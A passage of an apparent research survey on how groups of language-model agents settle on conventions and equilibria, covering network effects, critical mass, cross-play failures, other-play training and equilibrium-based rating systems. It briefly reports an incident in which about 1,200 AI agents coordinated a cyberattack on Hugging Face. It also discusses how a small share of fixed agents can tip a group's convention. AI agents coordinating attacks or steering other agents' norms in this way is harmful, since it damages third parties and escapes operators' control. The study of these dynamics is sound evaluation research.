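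Flint and colleagues found the same tendency in the naming game, although it isn't a vote. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72%, 98% and 100% at successively larger sizes. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies enormously. It was two for Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

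Group size can also change which word the agents favour. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay". Larger groups can also agree less reliably. Past a certain size, Llama 3.1 groups choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", increasingly failed to settle on either word.

For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation for the share xₖ of agents that have memory k:

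dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term on the right represents agents that leave memory k, and the sum represents those that arrive at it. The equation is deterministic and every agent begins with an empty memory, so a very large group always follows the same path into the same basin of attraction.

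For some word pairs, both conventions are stable, but a large group that starts with empty memories reaches only one of them. Running the test a thousand times would not show that the other is also stable. Repeated runs with a small group will sometimes reach both, but the proportions don't carry over to a larger group.

### Who meets whom

In the experiments so far, any two agents could meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on networks in which each agent had three fixed neighbours. They tested eight networks with three lengths of memory, running each combination 18 times, for 432 runs in all. Half the networks had short paths between agents and little clustering, while the rest had tighter clusters or longer paths.

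Within about 200 encounters, at least half the runs were down to three letters or fewer. But only a minority of runs reached a single convention in the first 400 of 1,600 encounters, the early window that the researchers examined.

A group can stay split while most of its pairs match. Suppose sixteen agents have three neighbours each, which makes 24 links, and the network is two halves joined by two of those links. Each half uses its own name. If every link is equally likely to be used, pairs match 22 times in 24, or 92% of the time. The split is also an equilibrium, since even an agent with a neighbour in the other half matches two of its three neighbours and would match only one if it switched. If anyone could meet anyone, pairs would match only 47% of the time under the same split, and an agent would do slightly better by switching. The network therefore has equilibria that a freely mixing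 group doesn't.

The measured results fit this picture. At the end of the runs on clustered networks, pairs matched 89% to 94% of the time, depending on memory length, but these groups kept more letters in use than those on the other networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that memory affected how quickly the two types of network settled, in opposite ways. A run has settled once the number of letters in use stops changing much, even if several remain. When agents remembered ten encounters, clustered networks settled after about 190 encounters and the others after 615. When agents remembered only two, clustered networks settled after 926 and the others after 419. An evaluator who stopped a test as soon as the number of letters levelled off could easily mistake a lasting split for agreement.

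*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the stored choice probabilities for the same four models and eleven word pairs. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network. In 40 of those, the same word won most runs regardless of the network. Sparse networks usually slowed agreement, in one case by a factor of 12.

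In the other two combinations, the network changed which convention won. When GPT-4o agents could all meet each other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Adding agents to the test where all could meet would therefore have increased confidence in the wrong prediction for agents with four neighbours.

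Passaro and colleagues' groups agreed far more often than Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's, but the experiments also differ in the models, the number of names and the length of the runs, so the difference can't be attributed to group size. Both studies show that an evaluator should use the same pattern of contacts as the intended system, or at least test more than one pattern.

### Critical mass

A group may abandon even an established convention if enough agents keep using an alternative. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that gets the rest of the group to switch. These agents need not be hostile, since an old program that can write dates in only one format would have the same effect.

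A simple model shows why the critical mass can be well below half. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last three partners used. Let p be the share of fixed agents in a large, freely mixing group, and q the share of all agents that use the alternative, including the fixed ones. At least two of an agent's last three partners used the alternative with probability 3q² − 2q³. The group stops changing when

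q = p + (1 − p)(3q² − 2q³).

Full adoption, q = 1, always solves this equation. Any other solution satisfies p = u/(1 + u), where u = q(1 − 2q). The maximum of u is 1/8, at q = 1/4, so other solutions exist only if p is at most 1/9. Once the fixed agents make up more than about 11% of the group, full adoption is the only resting point. If agents remember five partners instead of three, the threshold rises to about 17%, because a larger sample is less likely to be misleading.

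This rule treats both names alike, so the threshold is the same in both directions. The thresholds differ if agents are biased in how they respond to mixed evidence. For example, if agents use M whenever at least one of their last three partners did, even a few M users can convert a group that uses Q, because each converts more than one other agent on average. But a group that uses M switches completely to Q only if at least two-thirds of its members always use Q.

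Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass in groups of language models, meaning the share of agents fixed on an alternative name that is needed to overturn a convention. It ranged from 2% for one name in Llama 3 groups to 67% for one name in Llama 2 groups. Earlier experiments with people had put it at about 25%. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three encounters and the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. Llama 3.1 groups that began with everyone on the weaker name abandoned it without any fixed agents.

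*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of fixed agents needed to switch a group from one word to another. It tested every pair among eight words for emotions, using four open-weight models (models that anyone can download). With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were closer, at 21% and 29%. In a third pair, the group abandoned one word on its own, and no share of fixed agents could bring it back.

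Because the threshold depends on the alternative, a convention has no single degree of stability. Flint and colleagues also show that intermediate conventions can lower the threshold for reaching a given alternative, so testing a convention against that alternative alone may overstate its stability.

These figures come from a large-group equation like the one above, which the researchers checked against simulations. They found that the critical mass can vary substantially from run to run in small groups, so one run in which a group of 24 keeps its convention with three fixed agents present is weak evidence that the group would keep it again. Passaro and colleagues found that, for most models, groups on networks were easier to move away from their convention than freely mixing groups, although the result also depended on where the fixed agents were.

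The length of the test can also decide the result. For three of their four models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if this happened within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports simulations of simple rule-following agents and a fixed minority that could move around the network. In many settings, the minority always won if the simulation ran for long enough. Language-model agents may behave differently, but neither a reported critical mass nor a prediction based on stochastic stability means much without the time allowed for the change.

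### When a change outlasts its cause

Removing the fixed agents doesn't always restore the old convention. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and then stated its own position. The agents had no payoffs, so the outcomes are stable states of a process rather than Nash equilibria, but an evaluator still faces the problem that more than one stable state is possible.

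Let m be the first opinion's lead, which is the share of agents that support it minus the share that don't. The researchers found that an agent's chance of supporting it closely followed

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion. This is the logit choice formula with the majority's lead and the agent's leaning in place of the payoffs.

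When β is 2 and h is 0.1, each agent leans mildly towards the first opinion. If more than about 40% of agents in a large group start out supporting that opinion, support settles at about 99%. If fewer do, it settles at about 3% or 4%, even though every agent leans towards the first opinion. If h rises above about 0.27, the stable state with low support disappears, and the group ends up supporting the first opinion from any start.

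De Marzo and colleagues found two stable states for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with ChatGPT. For one of Gemma's pairs, groups of 50 that started evenly split always moved to the same side, but nearly all those that started with 90% on the other side stayed there. When the researchers added enough agents whose opinions were fixed to move a group across the boundary between the two states, and later removed them, the group stayed in its new state. With another pair, which had only one stable state, the group returned to its original state.

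Evaluators may therefore find a deployed group in a state they could not have predicted from its current members. Two groups with the same agents and prompts can differ because of something that happened to one of them weeks earlier.

### From a test group to a deployed one

A test could easily differ from the deployed system in size, duration and pattern of contact all at once. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A test with 24 freely mixing agents would have predicted such a group's conventions poorly, even with the same model.

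Simulating from stored choice probabilities lets an evaluator try many group sizes and networks with little compute, but the method requires agents to have few options and a short memory. Even with only two names to choose from, the number of possible histories grows about fourfold with each additional encounter an agent remembers. Agents that exchange long messages have far too many possible histories to measure this way. For them, an evaluator would have to run live groups of several sizes and see whether the favoured convention changes as the group grows.

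The membership of a deployed group can also change. Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, apart from any fixed agents, and most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Flint and colleagues warn in *Indirect tipping* that a change in the mix of models could make a group vulnerable when it wasn't before. If an operator replaces some of the agents with a newer model, the existing convention may survive because the newcomers adapt to it, or fail because the new model switches more readily. An evaluator can test this by putting the new model into a group that already uses the convention and adding a few agents fixed on an alternative, but not by starting every agent with an empty memory.

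## Results with copies of one agent and with unfamiliar partners

In many of the experiments described so far, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. This setup, called self-play, is easy to run because it requires building only one agent. But it tends to hide the selection problem, because copies often settle on the same equilibrium, while a separately built agent may settle on a different one.

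In the stag hunt, suppose one developer's agent always hunts stag and another's always hunts hare. Their self-play totals are 8 and 6, the top and bottom of the equilibrium range. When the two meet, the stag hunter gets 0, despite its better self-play score, and the hare hunter gets 3. Their total of 3 is half the worst equilibrium total. It can fall outside the equilibrium range because the two agents' strategies don't form an equilibrium.

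With many developers, the loss depends on how mixed their agents are. If a share s of all agents hunt stag, the average total is 6 + 2s in self-play and 8s² − 6s + 6 in random pairs. When half hunt stag, these averages are 7 and 5. Random pairs average less than the worst equilibrium whenever some agents, but fewer than three-quarters, hunt stag.

If two conventions are equally good, self-play gives no sign that they differ. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game that has this problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send a free signal by leaving a light on or off, or she can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.) The table shows the joint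 reward when the players use the light:

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses "on" for cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice uses "on" for dog | −10 | 10 |

Two agents with opposite conventions both score a perfect 10 in self-play but −10 when paired with each other. Removing the wall scores 5 with any partner that reports what it sees, so signalling has a higher expected score only if the chance of sharing a convention is above 75%.

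Most of the models signalled too readily, and the cross-play scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked with copies of itself. In one failed game, it noted that nothing favoured either meaning and chose one anyway, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, considered the opposite meaning natural. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. Newer models show no clear trend. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

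### When copies fail to coordinate

Copies of one agent don't necessarily share a convention. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance, the rate at which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to 5%. Instead, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The model behaved as if it and its copy shared a convention they didn't have.

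In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies more broadly. They told each of 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had the copies choose once, without messages or memory. The two-player tests covered seven types of game with two to ten actions. They rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option wouldn't be mistaken for coordination, a risk given how much shuffling the options lowered matching rates in GT-HarmBench.

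A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the worst joint outcome. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, two stag hunters would score 1, two hare hunters 0, and a mismatched pair −1. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Two much smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in stag hunts. These averages don't show which equilibrium the pairs reached, because a score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of pairs reached all stag and 20% all hare, or that 90% reached all stag and 10% were mismatched.

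Some games instead reward players for choosing different actions, as when two robots should search different rooms. In these games, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies kept making the same choice. If two copies see the same prompt and choose independently between two actions, they can differ at most half the time. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them, such as their player numbers. Self-play can therefore understate how well an agent would do with other partners, as well as overstate it. For example, an agent that always picks the first room fails with its copy but succeeds every time with a partner that always picks the second.

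Adding players made coordination harder. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested two teams of two or three agents each, but left out the two strongest models because of cost. With three actions to choose from, most of the remaining models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

### Stag hunts with mixed models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in one stag hunt: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters got 0 and hare hunters got 3. They also tested groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family. In half the conditions, every agent could broadcast a single word before choosing.

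| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four model families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same families | 52.2% | 100% |

In this stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If they choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, that chance must be above about 67% for each of them. Agents that would risk hunting stag with one partner might reasonably refuse with three.

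Without messages, the groups with same-family pairs did much better, which fits the idea that models from the same family share habits. But these groups also contained fewer families, so they were less likely to include a model that keeps choosing hare. The study had no groups of four copies of one model, which would have shown how each family plays with copies of itself. Total payoffs in the paired groups averaged 17.9 with a spread of 11.8, which suggests that some groups did very well and others badly.

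Messages worked partly because the agents didn't first have to agree on what the messages meant. The word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds, names the action directly. In the cat-and-dog game, a player can also signal with the light without losing any reward, but the players haven't agreed on what the light means.

Messages are less useful when the desired outcome isn't an equilibrium. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a game in which four players put tokens into a shared pot, the experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally, and players can then pay to punish each other. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token it puts in. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 because other agents exploited and punished those that announced cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, a contributor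 gets back one token for each token it puts in, so every combination of contributions is an equilibrium if nobody punishes. In this version, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. The paper's check on GPT-4o and o1-preview used only the version with a multiplier of 4, so it doesn't confirm the stag-hunt result for those models.

An unfamiliar partner can also change what a model does. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for all 12 ordered pairings of four models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with their own copies but defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that mostly defected. By contrast, under one of the Battle of the Sexes prompts, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the option that favoured the first player. That prompt also listed this option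 first, so either cue could explain the agreement.

Scores don't always collapse when different models play together. Researchers often study coordination with Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between these figures, though the evidence is preliminary. This may be because both models' training data covered the game's usual conventions. Such knowledge can still cause mismatches. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that the player receiving a hint often assumed the player giving it was following a well-known convention when it wasn't.

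Belonging to the same family seems to help models coordinate in other tasks as well. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better without communication. A test that mixes two versions of one developer's model may therefore be weak evidence of how they would coordinate with a rival developer's model.

### Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

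In zero-shot coordination, separately built agents have to work together without having communicated or practiced together before. Their developers can't agree on a strategy for the particular game, but they can agree on a general training method. The aim is to find a method that leads the agents to compatible strategies.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained with its own copy learns to pull one of the nine, because that gives the highest reward. But a separately trained agent may have learned any of the nine, so the pair matches one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they always match and earn 0.9.

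Other-play is a training method that finds this answer. It looks for the joint policy π that maximises

E over φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where J is the expected reward and π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy. Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ is one of them, drawn at random. In practice, each agent trains in a version of the game with randomly swapped labels. Swapping the nine equal levers sends the partner to a different one most of the time, so any of them is worth 0.11, while no relabelling moves the tenth. Other-play is thus a selection rule, and here it picks the lowest-paying of the ten pure equilibria.

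In Hanabi, the colours of the cards are interchangeable in the same way. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and paired agents trained by the same method:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
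| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are practically identical, so they do not show that agents trained by the standard method almost always fail together. Other-play helped a lot. Card prediction, an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable, helped slightly more on its own.

Cross-play results also depend on how different the partners are. Hu and colleagues had 20 people from a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with an agent from earlier self-play research. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would do with people. The same caution applies to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026),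 in which driving agents from five seeds did about as well with each other as with their own copies. This is good evidence that the training method doesn't produce a different convention with each seed, but another company's cars could still follow a different convention.

The main objection to other-play is that someone has to specify the symmetries. Hu and colleagues assumed that the designers know them. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead trained a sequence of agents, each learning to respond to the one before it, and got competitive results without specifying any symmetries. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea without success. The later work differed in training all the agents at the same time.

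The result of other-play also depends on which symmetries are used. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to a wider set that includes changes other than relabelling. Two developers who both use other-play, but with different sets of symmetries, could train agents that rely on different behaviour from a partner.

Language models make this harder because they respond to labels that other-play ignores. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play both roles in another game, where players can coordinate on the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward. Either choice is sensible if the partner makes the same one.

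### A definition of compatible agents

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, define compatibility for two agents that play a game for T rounds. Call an equilibrium efficient if no other equilibrium gives both players more. The agents are compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is an efficient equilibrium σ\* such that

(1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(σ\*) − uᵢ(aₜ)] ≤ ε for both players i.

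Here aₜ is the pair of actions in round t, and ε is the average shortfall the evaluator will accept. Players may have private information about their own payoffs, and the condition must hold whatever those payoffs are.

In the stag hunt, the only efficient outcome is for everyone to hunt stag. Two hare hunters are in equilibrium, but each falls short of the efficient payoff by 1 point per round, so they aren't compatible for any ε below 1. A stag hunter and a hare hunter fall short by 4 points and 1 point, respectively. In Battle of the Sexes, both pure equilibria are efficient, so a pair that settles on either one is compatible. An agent that insists on A and an agent that insists on B are each compatible with their own copies but not with each other, so an evaluator can't establish that two agents are compatible by testing each one alone.

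Agents may fail to cooperate with outsiders even when every pair in their group is compatible. Loftin and colleagues prove this with agents that open each game with a sequence of moves that works like a password, which lets members recognise each other and cooperate. An outsider that guesses the sequence has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of being right, where N is the number of actions and k is the length of the sequence, or 1 in 1,024 with two actions and ten moves. The result holds even if the members also adapt well enough to do almost as well against any partner as the best fixed action would.

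An outsider can learn the password by watching members play each other. Loftin and colleagues show that the outsider needs to imitate members only during the opening, and can then commit to a strategy whose best reply is good for the partner. Learning to do this takes far fewer observations than learning to imitate a member for the whole game, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the opening. The method also requires records of how the partners behave, which a developer may not have before deployment.

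### What the choice of partners assumes

Some evaluations supply the partners. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Melting Pot does this for reinforcement-learning agents. Each scenario combines an environment with a background population of ready-made agents whose behaviour the designers control. The agents under test join this population, and the score is the tested agents' average reward, excluding the background agents. In the Melting Pot contest, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 scenarios they hadn't seen.

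The Concordia contest applied this approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of scenario. In resident mode, most players are copies of the tested agent and a minority come from the background population. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority. The designers based the background players on familiar human patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. The leading submissions also played each other.

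The designers largely choose the equilibrium when they choose the background population. Suppose a visitor in a stag hunt meets background players one at a time, and a share b of them hunt stag. An agent that always hunts stag outscores one that always hunts hare only if b is above the usual threshold of 3/4, so the designers' choice of b decides the ranking. An agent that could recognise its partner's type would average 3 + b and beat both, which makes a varied population a good test of adaptation. In resident mode, the tested agent mostly meets copies of itself, so the result depends more on its own convention.

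A high score may also have little to do with how well an agent works with partners. The winner of the Melting Pot contest used hard-coded rules for particular environments, and Tešić and colleagues found that the top submissions were more likely to score well where cooperation wasn't needed. In the Concordia contest, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Several participants reported much better results in the development scenarios, so their agents may have learned to suit those scenarios.

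Every Concordia agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, with different code around it. Smith and colleagues chose this to keep the contest fair, and it prevents a team from winning by paying for a stronger model. But it also means that all the players, including those from rival teams, share one model's tendencies. The contest is therefore a better test of how agents handle unfamiliar situations than of how they handle partners that run on unfamiliar models.

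The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* require funding proposals to state whether agents meet copies of themselves or a distribution of other players, and to describe that distribution. Without this information, a reader can't tell which equilibrium the test favours. The description should cover which models the partners run on and whether the partners can adapt during a game.

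### When developers choose separately

The same problem arises in deployment if each developer trains an agent to behave well without coordinating with the others. For example, two developers might both want a high total payoff and equal shares in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Both have their agents alternate between A and B, but one developer's agents start with A and the other's start with B. With Nash's payoffs, each agent averages 1.5 in self-play. When the two developers' agents meet, they mismatch in every round and each averages −2.5. The developers agree on what a good outcome is, but that agreement isn't enough to select an equilibrium.

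Agents that notice this mismatch could repair it, but not by a fixed rule. If both repeat their last action, they remain mismatched. If each repeats it with probability one-half, they match in the next round half the time and need two tries on average. Random repair works when a few failures do little harm, but it doesn't help in a single encounter with very high stakes.

Developers may also give their agents different initial beliefs about things the agents can't observe. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threat is real. If the threatening agent believes that the target puts this chance at 30%, it may commit to the threat. If the target actually puts it at 10%, it will refuse, and both agents will end up with the outcome they least wanted,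 even though each acted reasonably on its own beliefs.

Developers could avoid both problems by building one agent together, or by agreeing in advance on how their agents will behave towards each other. Competing companies may not be willing to do either. A more modest agreement would cover only the most dangerous encounters and specify a bargaining procedure and a way to form shared beliefs from evidence that both sides can see. Averaging the agents' stated beliefs wouldn't work well, because an agent may gain by misreporting its own. In the example, the target would have an incentive to claim that it doesn't believe the threat.

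Hayler and colleagues propose that developers add the same short text of general principles to their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version includes an instruction to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this text, agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and earned 5. It reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. A shorter text, found by automated search, worked even better for Grok but helped only modestly when different models played together.

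The handwritten text helped much less when models wrote programs instead of choosing each action directly. It can also make agents too cautious. In games where the players had time to develop a convention, they kept choosing the safe option instead. Hayler and colleagues consider this better than relying on a convention that the partner may not share, and it is when the penalty for a mismatch is as large as in their game. When the penalty is small and the agents will meet many times, this caution could lose them more payoff than it protects.

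## Ratings that depend on a chosen equilibrium

In the tests described so far, agents play a game and the evaluator observes which equilibrium they reach. Some rating systems build a second game, called the evaluation game, from the results. Its strategies are the models and tasks. For instance, one imaginary player chooses a model and another chooses a task. The payoffs come from the recorded scores. The evaluator computes an equilibrium of this game and rates each model by how well it does at that equilibrium.

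Nobody plays the evaluation game, so the evaluator can't learn from any run which equilibrium is right. If the game has several equilibria, the evaluator has to choose one, and the ranking of the models can depend on that choice.

### Why evaluators build a game at all

A plain average depends on how many tasks of each kind happen to be in the test. Suppose three models take two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
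|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model Z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding a copy of Task 2 raises Y's average to 0.67 and lowers Z's to 0.33, although the copy contains no new information about either model.

Elo ratings, which began in chess and have since been used on public leaderboards for language models, have the same weakness. An agent's Elo rating rises if the evaluator adds copies of an opponent that the agent beats. Elo also assumes that skill lies on a single scale. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows this assumption failing for three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a policy network beat Zen essentially every time, Zen beat a version of AlphaGo with a value network 60% of the time, and the value-network version beat the policy-network version 70% of the time. Elo can't represent such a cycle, and the ratings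 implied that the policy-network version had a 59% chance of beating the value-network version, when the true figure was 30%.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rating called Nash averaging to deal with both problems. For agents that compete directly, let pᵢⱼ be the probability that agent i beats agent j, and let

Aᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)).

Two imaginary players each choose a probability distribution over the agents. One player's payoff is the expected value of A, and the other's is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. If p\* is an equilibrium strategy, the ratings are

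n = A p\*,

which is each agent's expected log-odds of beating an opponent drawn from p\*. The version for tasks replaces the second player with one that chooses tasks on which the models score badly. Each model's rating is then its expected score on the task player's equilibrium mix.

When the game has several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. This equilibrium is unique because in a two-player zero-sum game any average of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, so the strategies form a convex set, and entropy has a single maximum on a convex set.

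Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate how Nash averaging handles duplicates with three agents in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. The three are equally good, and both a plain average of the log-odds and Nash averaging rate them at 0. Adding a second copy of C moves B up to 1.15 and A down to −1.15 under the plain average. Under Nash averaging, every agent stays at 0 because the two copies share the one-third weight that C had in the equilibrium.

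Balduzzi and colleagues present this invariance as a general property, but it can fail when different equilibria give different ratings. In the game with models X, Y and Z, the model player always chooses X. Since X scores 1 on both tasks, the task player has no reason to prefer either one, and any mix of tasks is part of an equilibrium. If q is the probability of Task 2, Y's rating is q and Z's is 1 − q, so either could come second. The maximum-entropy equilibrium sets q to 1/2, so Y and Z tie. Adding a copy of Task 2 gives each of the three tasks a maximum-entropy probability of 1/3, which raises Y's rating to 0.67 and lowers Z's to 0.33, the same ratings as under the plain average.

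Even so, the choice of equilibrium has a limited effect on ratings in two-player zero-sum games. All equilibria have the same payoffs and are interchangeable, so every strategy that appears in at least one equilibrium has the same top rating in all of them. The choice can only affect the ratings of strategies that appear in no equilibrium, like Y and Z.

Nash averaging is limited to two-player zero-sum games because the argument for a single maximum can fail in other games. In a stag hunt, for example, the equilibria have different payoffs, and an even mix of all stag and all hare is not an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games can also take an impractical amount of computation.

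As a test, Balduzzi and colleagues re-rated 20 agents, including a human player and some simple baselines, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best AI agents, several of which had better average scores. This tie depends on using a task player that targets the agents' weaknesses, which puts more weight on games where humans still did well. The researchers used whichever equilibrium their solver found rather than the one with maximum entropy. That choice doesn't affect the human's place in the top group, but it might affect some lower ratings.

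Nash averaging can also turn a small measurement error into a large change in ratings. In another example from the same paper, three agents form a cycle, but one also has an overall advantage of size ε. When ε is below 1/2, all three agents are rated 0. When ε is just above 1/2, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strongest agent, and the rating of one of the others falls from 0 to −1.5.

### α-Rank

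Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced α-Rank in 2019 as a rating that avoids choosing among Nash equilibria. It replaces each player in the game with a population of m members that all use the same strategy. Now and then a mutant with another strategy appears, and it either takes over its population or dies out. If the new strategy earns Δ more than the old one, the mutant takes over with probability

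ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The resulting moves between combinations of strategies form a Markov chain, which is a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. Even harmful mutants take over occasionally, so the process can get from any combination to any other, and this guarantees a single long-run distribution. α-Rank scores a strategy by its share of that distribution, which Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a mass rating.

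The parameter α determines how much payoffs matter. When α is zero, a mutant's chance of taking over doesn't depend on its payoff. As α rises, takeovers that lower the payoff become very rare, especially those that lower it most. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the process spends e^(2α(m−1)) times as long in all hare as in all stag. With m = 50 members per population, that is about 2.7 times as long when α is 0.01 and about 18,000 times as long when α is 0.1.

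Users often increase α until the ranking stops changing, and in this game hare then ranks first. A common variant for very large α instead gives every harmful takeover the same small probability. Leaving either equilibrium takes one harmful step, so this variant spends half its time in all stag and half in all hare. Both versions give a unique answer, but the answers differ because the versions make different assumptions about mistakes. Bergin and Lipman made the same point about stochastic stability.

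### A game of prompts, kings and rebels

A language-model leaderboard usually compares two models' answers to a prompt, which makes a game with three players more natural. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define one as follows:

- The king chooses a model. Its payoff runs from −1 to 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers its model's answer to the rebel's.
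- The rebel also chooses a model and gets the negative of the king's payoff. If it picks the same model as the king, it gets −1.
- The prompt player chooses a prompt. Its payoff is the size of the difference between the two answers, whichever is better.

Without the penalty for copying the king, both model players could settle on the same model, leaving the prompt player with no models to tell apart. The prompt player's interests conflict with those of the losing model player and match those of the winning one. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and different equilibria can produce different ratings.

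Given an equilibrium x, Liu and colleagues rate action a of player i by its regret, the change in payoff from switching to it:

rᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x).

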